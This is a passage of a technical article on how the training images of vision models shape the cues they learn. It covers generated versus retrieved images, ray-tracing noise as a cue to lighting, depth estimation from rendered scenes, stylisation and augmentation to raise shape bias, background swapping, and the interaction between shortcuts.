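| A child's recordings or ImageNet | Different | Different | Different |
| A child's recordings or equal hours of Kinetics | Same hours | Different | Different |

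Liu and He came closer to separating variety from quantity by training self-supervised models on each of six web collections and on a mixture that drew one-sixth of its images from each. They measured each model's average loss on new images from all six collections, where lower is better. The model trained on the mixture scored 1.871, compared with 1.912 for the best model trained on a single collection and 2.251 for the one trained on YFCC alone. Variety may have helped, but the mixture also contained images from every collection in the test. A fairer test would leave one collection out of the mixture and use it only for testing.

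More images can make up for a mismatch in selection, but inefficiently. In Torralba and Efros's tests of older detectors, one car from LabelMe was worth only 0.26 cars from PASCAL VOC when the test pictures came from PASCAL VOC. They estimated that a modest improvement would take ten times PASCAL VOC's 1,250 cars. Using LabelMe instead would require:

1,250 × 10 / 0.26 ≈ 48,000 cars

A direct test of selection would use two training sets showing the same objects in the same homes. One set could contain frames from a head-mounted camera, and the other photographs that the parents took and considered good enough to post. Each object would appear equally often and in the same number of rooms in both sets. If the model trained on the parents' photographs relied more on a central position or a standard view, the difference would have to come from how the parents chose and framed the pictures.

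## What rendered and generated images teach

In rendered images, any correlation between a visual cue and the correct answer must come from the scene settings or the graphics software. In generated images, it can come from the habits of the people who took the generator's training photographs, or from artifacts that the generator adds.

### Models that learned from a generator

*Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* (Singh, Navaratnam et al., 2024) compared four models trained only on images generated by Stable Diffusion with nine trained on photographs. SynResNet50 and SynViT-B are ordinary classifiers trained on 1.2 million and 16 million generated images, respectively. SynCLR is self-supervised and was trained on 600 million. SynCLIP was trained on 371 million, each paired with the prompt that produced it.

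On the cue-conflict images, SynCLIP had the highest shape bias of all 13 models. SynViT-B had a higher shape bias than every other classifier and every self-supervised model. SynCLR scored about the same as MoCo v3, a self-supervised model trained on ImageNet.

Many of these comparisons are uneven. SynViT-B was trained on 13 times as many images as the ImageNet-trained ViT-B, and SynCLR's final classification layer was trained with ImageNet photographs. The CLIP comparison is fairer because Singh and colleagues also tested versions trained on equal numbers of images. The table shows the versions trained on 371 million.

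| Training images | ImageNet accuracy | Shape bias | Accuracy kept in unusual settings | Accuracy kept on corrupted pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 66% | 52% | 61% | 52% |
| Generated images | 55% | 58% | 54% | 31% |
| A mixture | 66% | 60% | 61% | 52% |

An unusual setting might be an aeroplane in a forest. The corruptions include noise, blur and heavy compression. The last two columns give accuracy as a share of the model's accuracy on ordinary pictures.

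Training on generated images raised shape bias by 3 to 8 points at all four dataset sizes tested. Random answers can't explain the increase, because SynCLIP's score is further from 50% than CLIP's, but the cause may be that SynCLIP recognises fewer textures. In tests with unusual settings, the models trained on generated images did better than those trained on photographs at the two smaller sizes and worse at the two larger ones.

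Singh and colleagues measured reliance on backgrounds using Xiao and colleagues' background gap, which is how much accuracy drops when an object is pasted onto a background from a random class instead of one from its own class.

| Model | Original pictures | Background of same class | Background of random class | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 95.4% | 87.0% | 81.4% | 5.7 |
| SynResNet50 | 66.4% | 44.4% | 35.8% | 8.5 |
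| ViT-B | 96.0% | 87.5% | 79.6% | 7.9 |
| SynViT-B | 87.7% | 77.0% | 71.6% | 5.4 |
| DINOv2 | 98.0% | 91.9% | 86.0% | 6.0 |
| SynCLR | 96.2% | 86.6% | 80.4% | 6.2 |
| CLIP | 93.3% | 83.1% | 77.2% | 5.9 |
| SynCLIP | 84.8% | 71.2% | 65.8% | 5.3 |

Singh and colleagues conclude that the two groups depend on backgrounds about equally, which fits every pair but the one with SynResNet50, out of four. That exception is odd because the prompts for SynResNet50's training images placed each object in one of 365 kinds of place. If the places were chosen at random, they should have weakened the link between object and background. However, SynResNet50 lost 22 points as soon as the objects were cut out and pasted, so it may simply perform poorly on edited pictures.

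The largest differences were in robustness. Averaged over ten kinds of corruption, ResNet-50 kept 66% of its accuracy and SynResNet50 kept 34%. ViT-B kept 70% and SynViT-B kept 50%. Most of the models trained on generated images were also easier to fool with adversarial changes. Singh and colleagues suggest that photographs already contain noise, blur and compression, so models learn to tolerate them, while generated images are too clean. Adding the same corruptions to the generated training images would test this. SynCLIP has a stronger shape bias than CLIP but much weaker resistance to corruption, although earlier work had linked a stronger shape bias with better resistance.

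### Do generated images lack texture?

Singh and colleagues suggest that generated images vary a great deal in shape, which would explain the higher shape bias, but may lack variety in texture. The lack of variety would explain the result only if textures are similar across categories. If all the images are rather smooth, for example, cows and cats have similar surfaces, so texture does little to distinguish them and a model has to use shape. But if every generated cow has the same hide and every cat the same fur, texture predicts the category better than it does in photographs, and a model should rely on it more.

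The choice of prompt also matters. Singh and colleagues compared three versions of SynViT-B, each trained on 16 million images from Stable Diffusion.

| Prompts | ImageNet accuracy | Shape bias | Accuracy kept on corrupted pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class name alone | 51% | 56% | 42% |
| Class name and a caption | 60% | 45% | 44% |
| 80 standard templates from CLIP | 55% | 69% | 54% |

Shape bias varied by 24 points with the same generator and the same number of images, so it makes little sense to give a single shape bias for "generated images". The prompt templates may have raised shape bias by adding variety in texture. They include prompts for a sculpture, a toy and an origami version of each object, and an origami cow keeps some of a cow's shape but not the texture of its hide. Comparing models trained with and without those templates would show whether they are responsible.

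Experiments on images with no recognisable objects give some support to the idea that smoothness matters. In *Harnessing Synthetic Datasets*, Benarous, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2023) trained networks on fractals, which are patterns that repeat at different scales, and on the output of image generators, most of them untrained. Such images cost almost nothing to make and don't reflect photographers' habits. The networks with the highest shape bias had learned from the smoothest-looking images, which came from a generator with random settings. But those networks did not stand out when classifying small ImageNet photographs. The networks that did best had learned from what was probably the most varied set, so a high shape bias was a poor guide to how useful the training images were.

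### Generated images or the photographs behind them

An image generator's output can't contain more information about its training photographs than the photographs do, so Geng, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images*, asked whether it is better to train on the photographs directly. They used Stable Diffusion 1.5, which was trained on LAION-2B, a public collection of web images. For each of five recognition tasks, they made one training set with the generator and another by searching LAION-2B for relevant images, then fine-tuned the same CLIP model separately on each set.

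The retrieved photographs matched or beat the generated images on every task. The difference was largest for identifying types of aircraft, where a linear probe on the original CLIP model was right 64.9% of the time. Fine-tuning on 139,000 generated images raised accuracy to 68.7%, while the same number of retrieved photographs raised it to 82.7%. It took 500,000 generated images to match the accuracy reached with 15,000 retrieved photographs.

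Even then, the two models differed. Both scored about 72% with a probe, but without one, the model trained on photographs named 39.5% of the aircraft correctly and the model trained on generated images named 28.9%. Geng and colleagues think this is because generated aircraft look like aircraft but have the wrong details. An Airbus A320 has one engine on each wing, but the generated A320s often had a different arrangement. If the number of engines varies within a type, it no longer helps identify the type, so a model is unlikely to learn it as a cue.

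The generator also leaves faint traces, such as blurred edges. To separate their effect from that of errors in content, Geng and colleagues added noise to the retrieved photographs and had Stable Diffusion remove it. At moderate strength, this adds the generator's traces but keeps details such as the number of engines correct. On ImageNet, accuracy hardly changed until the strength reached 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. On aircraft, any amount of this treatment lowered accuracy, but photographs treated at 0.5 were still much better for training than fully generated images, so errors in content must matter too.

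Adding generated images to the retrieved aircraft photographs made the model worse, but mixing real and generated images did not hurt performance in Singh and colleagues' CLIP comparison. Aircraft types differ in small details that the generator often gets wrong, so mixing may do more harm in recognizing aircraft than in general recognition.

Mixing generated images with photographs can also create a shortcut. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 photographs of cows but only 100 of yaks, and someone generates 900 yak images to even out the numbers. Every image with the generator's traces then shows a yak, so an image's source is strongly associated with its label (Cramér's V = 0.90). A model that answers "yak" when it detects the traces and "cow" otherwise gets 95% of the training images right but every photographed yak wrong. Using the same proportion of generated images for both animals would remove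 this association. Traces that appear equally in every training image can't predict the label either, though they may still leave the model badly prepared for photographs.

### What rendering offers

Rendering software can provide labels that are very hard to measure in a photograph, such as the exact surface reflectance at every pixel. It also lets an experimenter change the light, pose or material while keeping everything else the same.

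*Deep neural models for color classification and color constancy* tested networks that had learned to name surface colours under different lights. When the researchers changed the surroundings so that they no longer gave information about the light on the object, the networks did no better than one trained under a single light. The networks had evidently used the surroundings to compensate for the light. This change would be difficult to make in photographs without also changing the object.

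The drawback of training on artificial images is that a model can learn patterns specific to a narrow set of scenes. In *An intrinsic image network evaluated as a model of human lightness perception*, Murray, Brainard and colleagues found that a network trained to estimate reflectance did well on scenes like those in its training set but failed on a matching task with unfamiliar scenes.

A common response is domain randomisation, in which the experimenter varies the scenes' colours, textures, lights and camera positions at random instead of trying to make them realistic. No single setting then predicts the answer, and the model may handle a real scene as one more variation. The study described next trained a network on scenes with random shapes, surface patterns, lights and viewpoints. On new scenes made the same way, the network's typical error was only 0.028 on a reflectance scale from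 0 to 1. But randomising the scene does not remove correlations that the rendering software adds afterwards.

### Noise that reveals the light

Ray tracing, the usual way to render realistic images, estimates the light at each pixel by following a limited number of random paths and averaging the light they carry. Fewer of these paths connect a shadowed surface to a light source, so shadows tend to look grainier than brightly lit areas. Rasterisation avoids this noise but is less realistic.

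The grain matters because a matte surface's brightness is its reflectance multiplied by the light falling on it. A pale patch in shadow and a darker patch in direct light can look equally bright:

0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 × 1.0 = 0.3

When two patches in a rendered image are equally bright but one is grainier, a network can infer that the grainier patch is in shadow and must therefore have a paler surface. This cue would largely disappear in a photograph, because a sensor's noise depends mainly on how much light reaches it, and that is the same for both patches.

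In *Deep learning models for lightness constancy can exploit both natural lighting cues and rendering artifacts*, Flachot, Patel and colleagues (2024) trained networks to estimate reflectance from either ray-traced or rasterised images. The networks trained on rasterised images did about equally well on both kinds. Those trained on ray-traced images did best on ray-traced tests and worst on rasterised ones. Removing the shadows on the floor halved the ability of the networks trained on rasterised images to correct for lighting. In the networks trained on ray-traced images, removing shadows and shading reduced this ability by less than 10%.

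Flachot, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Deep neural networks trained for estimating reflectance and illumination achieve lightness constancy*, followed this with a fuller study. Each test scene contained a reference patch in shadow and a second patch under a lamp. The researchers found the reflectance at which the network judged the second patch to match the first, and scored the match like this:

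Score = (log r − log b) / (log t − log b)

Here r is the reflectance at which the network finds a match, t is the reference patch's true reflectance, and b is the reflectance that would make the patches equally bright. If the reference has reflectance 0.4 and the second patch receives four times as much light, b is 0.1. A network that matches brightness gives 0.1 and scores 0, one that fully corrects for the lighting gives 0.4 and scores 1, and a match at 0.2 scores 0.5.

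The table shows average scores for networks trained and tested on ray-traced images with 128 paths per pixel.

| Test scenes | Score |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.97 |
| Local contrast made uninformative | 1.01 |
| Shadows on the floor removed | 0.95 |
| Shading and shadows on the surrounding objects removed | 0.87 |
| Both of these removed | 0.78 |
| All cues to the light removed outside the two patches | 0.07 |

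The last row is the direct test of rendering noise, because the researchers had left no other cue to the light. The networks scored 0.07, significantly above 0, and Flachot and colleagues conclude that the networks had learned to use the noise. But the effect is very small. People scored 0.04 in the same condition on rasterised images, which have no such noise, and 0.00 on the ray-traced version, so the noise did not seem to help them.

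The high scores in the other rows suggest a larger effect. On unaltered rasterised scenes, networks trained on rasterised images averaged only 0.79, and they depended much more on shadows. But ray tracing also simulates light more realistically, so its images may contain legitimate cues that rasterised ones lack. Even with shading and shadows removed from the objects and the floor, the walls and the cubes holding the patches still provided cues about the light. The experiments are good evidence that networks can learn from rendering noise, but they don't show how much of the 0.97 depends on it. Testing the same networks on ray-traced scenes with only the noise removed would measure this more directly.

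### Why depth estimators learn from rendered scenes

Rendered scenes are useful for training depth estimators mainly because they come with accurate depth labels. Yang, Kang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Depth Anything V2* that depth sensors often misjudge glass. Matching two views of a scene fails on plain or repetitive surfaces, and reconstructing depth from several photographs fails when things move. Measured depth maps also tend to blur thin objects such as chair legs. A network trained on these measured labels learns their errors too.

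Depth Anything V1, which used measured labels, scored 53.5% on a test of transparent surfaces, while V2 scored 83.6%. This fits Xu and colleagues' finding that V1 nearly always estimated the distance to the background behind glass, whereas V2 more often estimated the distance to the glass. But measured labels can't explain why V2's indoor version estimated the distance to the glass much more often than its outdoor version, since Yang and colleagues tuned both on rendered scenes. They tuned the indoor version on Hypersim, a collection of rendered rooms, and the outdoor version on Virtual KITTI, a rendered copy of the KITTI streets.

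According to Yang and colleagues, rendered scenes also have colours that are too clean and layouts that are too orderly, and they cover few kinds of scene. After training only on rendered scenes, even the largest network, built on the biggest DINOv2 encoder, misjudged the depth of clouds and placed a person's head at a different depth from the body. Its training images included few skies and no variety of people. Smaller networks transferred to photographs much worse.

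The solution has three steps:

1. Train a very large network, the teacher, on 595,000 rendered images.
2. Use the teacher to estimate depth in 62 million unlabelled photographs.
3. Train smaller networks, the students, on those photographs and the teacher's estimates.

The released students therefore learn from photographs, and rendered scenes affect them mainly through the teacher's labels. Training ignores the 10% of each photograph where the student and teacher disagree most, because the teacher is probably wrong in many of those places.

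Yang and colleagues tested the students on DA-2K, a set of about 1,000 photographs in which people had checked which of two points was nearer.

| Student | Rendered images only | Rendered images and photographs | Photographs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 89.8% | 94.1% | 95.3% |
| Base | 92.9% | 96.7% | 97.0% |
| Large | 96.0% | 97.3% | 97.1% |

The photographs helped the small student most. Once the teacher had labelled them, the rendered images added little or nothing.

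To compare the labels, the team trained a network twice on the same real photographs from the DIML collection. It scored 80.2% on DA-2K with the original depth labels and 89.7% with the teacher's. Because the photographs were the same, this is strong evidence that the teacher's labels were better for training. The advantage may come partly from the teacher's size and its DINOv2 encoder, as well as from the rendered scenes.

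The comparison with other estimators is less certain. V1 scored 88.5% on DA-2K, well below V2, but the two were about equal on older benchmarks. Yang and colleagues attribute this to errors in the older benchmarks' measured depths. However, they chose some DA-2K pairs because four estimators, including their own, disagreed about them. This overrepresents cases where models differ, so the gap is probably larger than it would be for randomly chosen points.

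Close resemblance to the test scenes mattered less than one might expect. A network trained only on Virtual KITTI, which imitates KITTI's street scenes, estimated depth to within a factor of 1.25 for 89.6% of the pixels in real KITTI pictures. For one trained only on Hypersim's indoor scenes, the figure was 92.8%. Hypersim has three times as many images, and its scenes are probably more varied. A network trained on Virtual KITTI may also learn rules that work for only one camera position.

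The survey *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes newer estimators that build on this approach by learning first from large, varied collections, then fine-tuning on rendered images, a teacher's labels or specialised data. It also highlights the move to newer encoders such as DINOv3. Rendered collections have grown too, and one now contains over a million images, more than V2's five sets combined. Any false cues in rendered images can directly affect a system trained on them last, whereas V2's students could pick them up only from the teacher's estimates.

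None of these comparisons shows whether rendered training changes how much a model uses height in the frame, apparent size or shading. To find out, someone would have to train the same network separately on measured and rendered labels for the same scenes, then repeat the tests that move and resize objects.

### Checking for a renderer's or generator's artefacts

1. Count how the label varies with the source of the image, including the software version, its settings and the prompt. If only some categories contain generated images, fix that first.
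2. Make a test in which no legitimate cue is left, as Flachot and colleagues did. A model that still does better than guessing is using something the experimenter overlooked. Include a model that has never seen the suspected artefact, because a flaw in the test could also raise the score.
3. Change only the artefact. For ray tracing, render the same scenes with more paths per pixel. Going from 128 to 1,024 should reduce the noise to about a third. Denoising is quicker, but can also erase fine texture.
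4. Set the artefact against the right answer. Adding grain to a brightly lit patch should make a model that uses rendering noise estimate a higher reflectance, even if the patch's average brightness stays the same.
5. Train a second model with different software and test both models on both kinds of image. If each does best on its own kind, both may depend on their software. If only one gets worse on the other kind, its training images are the more likely source of the problem.
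6. For a generator, pass photographs through it lightly, as Geng and colleagues did with their training pictures, and use them as test images. An ordinary model should do slightly worse on the treated photographs. If a model does better on them than on the originals, it probably relies on the generator's traces.
7. Finish with untouched photographs whose answers are known. A fall in accuracy here could also come from unfamiliar objects or layouts, so it is evidence of an artefact only if the earlier steps point to one.

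## Changing the training images to change the cues

Someone who has traced an unwanted cue to the training images can change those images and train the model again. For a classifier that recognises cows by their hides and by the grass around them, there are three main options:

- Destroy the cue. Blurring or painting over every hide leaves the model little to learn from hides.
- Make the cue uninformative. Grass stays in the pictures but appears behind cows and cats equally often.
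- Change the order in which the model learns cues. The model starts with coarse outlines, and fine texture appears only later in training.

Any of these changes can also affect cues that nobody meant to touch.

### Painting over texture

The best-known training set with the original textures removed is Stylized-ImageNet, which Geirhos and colleagues made for the same study as the cue-conflict images. They used style transfer to redraw every ImageNet photograph in the style of a painting picked at random from 79,434. A lemur keeps its outline, but unrelated brushstrokes replace the texture of its fur. They made the cue-conflict images with a different style-transfer method, so a network trained on Stylized-ImageNet could not do well on them just by getting used to one method's output.

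To check that the useful texture was gone, the researchers trained BagNets limited to patches 9 pixels wide. These networks had the right category among their top five answers 70.0% of the time on ordinary ImageNet, but only 10.0% of the time on the stylised pictures. ResNet-50, which can use the whole picture, fell much less, from 92.9% to 79.0%.

Training on stylised pictures raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%. The table shows how this affected its accuracy on ordinary photographs and its usefulness as a starting point for an object detector.

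| Training pictures | ImageNet accuracy | Detection score on PASCAL VOC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 70.7 |
| Stylised | 60.2% | 70.6 |
| Both | 74.6% | 74.0 |
| Both, then ordinary only | 76.7% | 75.1 |

The network trained only on stylised pictures was no better at detection than the ordinary one, so a strong shape bias was not enough by itself. Detection improved only when the training set mixed stylised and ordinary pictures.

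### Blur, noise, colour and cropping

Less drastic changes can also shift the preference towards shape. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (*The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, 2019) first tested whether shape is harder for convolutional networks to learn than texture. They drew large letters made of small copies of another letter, and trained networks to name either the large letter or the small one. The networks learned the large letters at least as accurately as the small ones, which suggests that the preference for texture comes mainly from the training images.

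Vision models rely more on texture than shape partly because training programs usually cut a random piece from each picture, sometimes as little as 8% of it, and enlarge it. A small piece of a cow picture may show plenty of hide but no outline. Training ResNet-50 on the centre of each picture instead raised its shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4%, but lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 76.6% to 70.7%.

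They then added other changes one after another, applying each to half of the training pictures. Each row below includes all the changes above it.

| Training | Shape bias | Shape answers | Texture answers | ImageNet accuracy | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.5% | 11.7% | 48.4% | 76.6% | 22.4% |
| Distorted colours | 25.8% | 15.3% | 44.2% | 76.9% | 28.1% |
| Blur | 30.7% | 17.2% | 38.8% | 76.8% | 29.0% |
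| Noise | 36.1% | 20.1% | 35.5% | 75.9% | 29.8% |
| Pieces covering at least 64% of the picture | 48.7% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 73.5% | 30.9% |
| Changes to 75% of pictures | 55.2% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 72.0% | 30.4% |
| Three times as much training | 62.2% | 38.3% | 23.3% | 71.1% | 30.5% |

Shape answers more than tripled, so the higher shape bias does not come only from recognising fewer textures. But most of the improvement on sketches came from the first change, distorting the colours. The later changes raised shape bias by another 36 points and accuracy on sketches by 2.4 points, but lowered ImageNet accuracy by 5.8 points. Someone who wants better accuracy on sketches would have little reason to go beyond the first few changes.

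### Swapping backgrounds

A background is easier to separate from the object than texture is, so an experimenter can keep the backgrounds and break only their link with the label. Roder and Schweighofer automated this in four steps:

1. Divide a few hundred training pictures into a grid and mark which squares contain the object.
2. Train a small network on these marks, then use it to separate object from background in the whole training set.
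3. Fill the hole in each background with a learned fill-in tool.
4. During training, paste each object onto a randomly chosen background, varying the object's size, position and angle.

In the Waterbirds training set, 3,498 of the 3,682 landbirds are on land and 1,057 of the 1,113 waterbirds are on water. This gives a Cramér's V of 0.87 between bird and background. In the fourth step, the program chooses the background without regard to the bird, which makes the expected association zero.

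In the hardest test, the training set left out the 240 exceptions, so every landbird was on land and every waterbird on water. An ordinarily trained ResNet-50 got 33.4% right on its worst combination of bird and background. Background swapping, trained from marks on 287 pictures, raised this to 92.2%. The best competing method reached 79.1% and needed an exact outline of the bird in every training picture.

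Retraining only a network's last layer, a popular remedy, depends on having pictures that contradict the shortcut. It scored 90.7% with them and 15.1% without them. General-purpose changes to the images, which blended pictures, pasted pieces of one into another and shifted their colours, lowered the worst score from 33.4% to 15.9%. Roder and Schweighofer suspect that these changes strengthened the reliance on background. If so, a change that weakens one cue can strengthen another even when it was not designed to affect either.

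The quality of the fill-in mattered little, since using plain average colour lowered the score by only a few points. Marks that missed parts of the bird did much more damage, probably because those parts stayed in the background and then appeared under the wrong label. Marks that included too much background did almost no harm.

These results may overstate the method's benefit, because the Waterbirds test pictures are also made by pasting birds onto backgrounds. The benefit was smaller on generated pictures of dogs in different settings. In the hardest version, the worst score rose from 51.3% to 64.3%, slightly below the score of the method with exact outlines.

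### Starting with poor vision

Newborns have blurry vision and see little contrast or colour. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) tested whether networks benefit from a similar start. They fitted curves to published measurements of human vision from birth to age 25, then used the curves to degrade the training images less and less as training went on. In one version, each pass through the images represented two months of life.

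Blur follows visual acuity. For a picture 224 pixels wide, an acuity of 20/600 gives a blur with a standard deviation of about 9 pixels, and normal 20/20 vision gives about 0.3. Colour comes in gradually, as a mixture of the grey and coloured versions of the picture. For contrast, the program treats the picture as a sum of waves and deletes those whose power falls below a threshold:

Threshold = P × β × (1 − C) / max(t/λ, 1)

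Here P is the power of the strongest wave, C is contrast sensitivity on a scale from 0 to 1, and t is age in months. The experimenter sets β, which controls how much is missing at birth, and λ, which controls how quickly it returns. With β at 0.0001 and C at 0, the program deletes every wave with less than a ten-thousandth of the strongest wave's power. This removes faint, fine texture but keeps strong outlines.

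Lu and colleagues chose their settings on 280,000 pictures, then reused them on ImageNet and on ecoset, which has 1.5 million pictures in 565 everyday categories. On ecoset, an ordinary ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 34% and an accuracy of 63.0%, while the version tuned for accuracy had a shape bias of 70% and an accuracy of 65.0%. A balanced version reached a shape bias of 83% but lost 4.3 points of accuracy, and the version tuned for shape reached 90%. These shape-bias scores are medians over the 16 categories, so they are not quite comparable with the others in this section.

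Contrast accounted for most of the effect. It gave a shape bias of 73% on its own, compared with 41% for blur alone and 85% for all three together, though each figure comes from a single training run.

To test the effect of order, the researchers used the same degrees of blur, contrast and colour but shuffled them in time. The network trained this way gave fewer shape answers, especially in the middle and later parts of training. This supports the idea that order matters, but the shuffled network was also trained on degraded pictures until the end, while the other finished on clear pictures like those in the test. Ending both schedules with the same period of clear pictures would be a fairer comparison.

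With the ordered schedule, a strong shape bias appeared after the equivalent of about 20 months and stayed fairly stable. By contrast, when Park and colleagues trained networks on planted textures, a single pass through the later pictures removed most of the effect of earlier training. This may be because texture predicted the category almost perfectly in their later pictures, so switching to it improved the networks' accuracy more.

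The balanced version was also more robust to severe image degradation. It was about twice as accurate as the ordinary network under noise, blur and bad weather, and three to four times as accurate when the image quality was poor. Some of this is unsurprising because its training included blur, but it did not include noise or snow.

### Line drawings and event cameras

Two other methods teach a network about edges before or while it trains on ordinary photographs. Li, Liu and Lee (2025), in *Learning More by Seeing Less*, converted photographs to line drawings and trained a network on the drawings first. They tested a ResNet-18 on STL-10, a small collection of images in ten categories.

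| Order of training | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on drawings |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 68.8% | 16.7% |
| Drawings only | 10.7% | 62.6% |
| Drawings, then photographs | 73.6% | 29.5% |
| Photographs, then drawings | 13.4% | 66.9% |

Training on drawings first helped, but whichever images came first, the network later lost much of what it had learned from them. Starting with pictures in the style of Matisse, Mondrian or Picasso also helped, though less, so part of the gain may come from simply having an extra stage. On ImageNet, a different network improved by only one point. Li and colleagues also found a shift towards shape on conflict images, but could test only the seven categories that STL-10 shares with the conflict image set.

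An event camera records only changes in brightness at each pixel, so edges stand out and plain areas produce no signal. In *The Shape of Events*, Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026) taught a ResNet-34 using a teacher network that had been trained on event-camera recordings of ImageNet pictures shown on a monitor. The ResNet-34 trained on only the original photographs, but its training targets combined the correct labels with the teacher's outputs.

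The student's shape bias rose from 21% to 38%, while its ImageNet accuracy fell from 73.9% to 69.7%. It handled missing colour and heavy JPEG compression better, but severe pixelation, which breaks up edges, worse. A student whose teacher was trained on computed edge maps improved nearly as much on sketches and on pictures with altered colours, but its shape bias rose only to 27%, and fine noise disrupted it more than the ordinary network. Much of the benefit therefore doesn't require an event camera, but resistance to fine noise seems to require something besides edges.

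Of the three methods, the developmental schedule produced the largest shift towards shape, and one version of it did not reduce accuracy. However, the three studies used different networks and images, and nobody has compared the methods under the same conditions.

### Whether more shape bias makes a better model

Many of these methods are based on the idea that models relying on shape will perform better on unfamiliar images. Geirhos and colleagues found early support for this idea. Their network trained on stylised images handled almost every kind of distortion better than the ordinary network did, with the exception of blur.

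However, stylising a picture not only removes texture but also exposes the network to many unusual colours and patterns, which could make it more tolerant of distortions in general. *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* (2021) tested this by training networks on edge maps as well as on stylised pictures. Edge maps raised shape bias but didn't consistently improve robustness, while stylised pictures improved robustness considerably. The higher shape bias may therefore be a by-product of stylisation and not the reason it helps.

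*Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024) compared 48 ResNet-50s that differed only in how they were trained on ImageNet. With the architecture fixed, many previously reported correlations disappeared. Shape bias had a strong negative correlation with accuracy on ordinary ImageNet-like pictures. On photographs chosen because they are hard to classify, only strongly texture-biased networks improved much. But the most texture-biased network, with a shape bias of 13%, was 10.4% behind the best, which had a shape bias of 17%. On several other tests, adversarially trained networks followed a different trend from the rest. None of the biases tested, including shape bias, predicted performance across all the kinds of unfamiliar picture.

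The correlation could reflect ImageNet, where texture helps with tasks such as telling apart dog breeds of similar build. It doesn't show that following shape makes a network worse. Lu and colleagues' accuracy-tuned network is a counterexample from ecoset, as it improved on both measures.

The best evidence for a link between encoding shape and robustness comes from Tripathi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2022), in *Robustifying Deep Vision Models Through Shape Sensitization*. They cut one picture into four pieces, shuffled them, and laid the edges of another picture on top. The network had to name the object in the edges and ignore the shuffled picture. Across several architectures, robustness correlated strongly with a measure of how much of a network's activations encode shape.

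The table shows three ResNet-50s from this study. The second learned to name both the shape and the texture of stylised pictures.

| Training | ImageNet accuracy | Error score on corrupted pictures | Edge drawings | Silhouettes | Conflict images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.4% | 75.0 | 13.8% | 54.4% | 18.2% |
| Shape and texture | 76.9% | 67.5 | 22.5% | 55.6% | 21.4% |
| Edges over shuffled pictures | 77.1% | 58.5 | 35.6% | 54.4% | 21.4% |

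The last two networks did equally well on the conflict images, but their error scores on corrupted pictures differ by 9 points. Edge training also more than doubled accuracy on edge drawings without improving accuracy on silhouettes, so this network may have become better at reading edges and ignoring clutter rather than at recognising outlines. A ResNet-101 did improve on silhouettes, from 49% to 61%. Tripathi and colleagues conclude that encoding shape causes the robustness, but practice with cluttered pictures could produce both the shape encoding and the robustness.

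As the visual anagrams showed, a high shape bias doesn't guarantee recognition of overall shape. Lu and colleagues found something similar with scenes whose parts together form a hidden shape, such as a cat. An ordinary ResNet-50 named the shape in 8.7% of the scenes, one trained on stylised pictures in 14.3%, and the developmental version tuned for shape in 36.2%. Kihara and colleagues reused networks' activations for 19 other tasks. A network trained on both stylised and ordinary pictures did worse than an ordinary network on 12 of them.

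Anyone who wants a robust model should therefore measure robustness directly, on the distortions and settings that matter.

### When suppressing one cue strengthens another

A model that stops using one shortcut may do worse on pictures where a different one is misleading. This is known as the Whac-A-Mole effect, after a 2023 study by Li and others. Their test pictures show cars with two shortcuts, the background and an object that often appears beside the car. Reducing models' reliance on one increased their reliance on the other.

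Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, offers an explanation using a simple linear model in which cues add up like votes. If a cue is right with probability p in training, and the cues make their mistakes independently, its vote has this strength:

Strength = ln(p / (1 − p))

Suppose an outline is right 80% of the time, grass 90% and a fence 86%, which gives them strengths of 1.4, 2.2 and 1.8. For a picture of a cow with a clear outline, the model adds the strength of each cue that points to a cow and subtracts the strength of each missing cue. It answers "cow" if the total is above zero.

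| Cow with | Original training | Fence made uninformative | Fence and grass made uninformative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass and fence | 5.4 | 3.6 | 1.4 |
| Grass only | 1.8 | 3.6 | 1.4 |
| Fence only | 1.0 | −0.8 | 1.4 |
| Neither | −2.6 | −0.8 | 1.4 |

Once the fence is uninformative, the model gets cows behind a fence with no grass wrong, because the fence no longer compensates for the missing grass. The strength of grass is still 2.2, but a test that changes only the grass would now show a larger loss, which would make the model appear to rely more on grass than before. The worst total improves from −2.6 to −0.8, although the answer is still wrong.

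In simulations, this theory correctly predicted the direction of the change in accuracy in 99.4% of 19,200 cases. Alavi also reports the predicted pattern in deep networks trained on pictures with several planted cues. When the cue was changed in only half of the training pictures, just 35% of the predicted losses occurred, because the model still gave the cue some weight. Deep networks may also learn new features to replace a lost cue, which the theory leaves out. *MiMu* (2025), a study of methods for reducing several shortcuts at once, describes the interactions between shortcuts as still unknown.

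The opposite happened in Stojnić and colleagues' work on camera traces, where a layer trained to hide compression settings also made an encoder less sensitive to the camera. A possible explanation is that compression and cameras both leave faint patterns in the pixels, so an encoder may represent them with some of the same features, and removing those features weakens both. Grass and a fence, by contrast, look nothing alike, so removing one leaves the other intact.

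The methods also differ. The added layer altered the activations of a finished model and was not learning to name objects, so its training did not encourage reliance on a substitute cue. Retraining a classifier on edited pictures does encourage it, because any remaining shortcut still helps the classifier reach the right label. Planting two similar cues in one set of pictures and two dissimilar cues in another, then applying both methods to each set, would show whether the method or the similarity of the cues matters more.

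Changing related cues together can avoid some of the problem. For example, swapping the whole background replaces both the grass and the fence, but it leaves shortcuts on the animal itself, such as an ear tag.

### Testing before and after

A survey, *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), points out that evaluations often check only whether a model avoids the known shortcuts. The following procedure tests the other cues as well:

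1. List every candidate cue, including those that seemed harmless, and fix the tests for all of them before changing anything.
2. Train several models on the original pictures and several on the changed ones, from different random starts. Use the same architecture and the same total amount of training.
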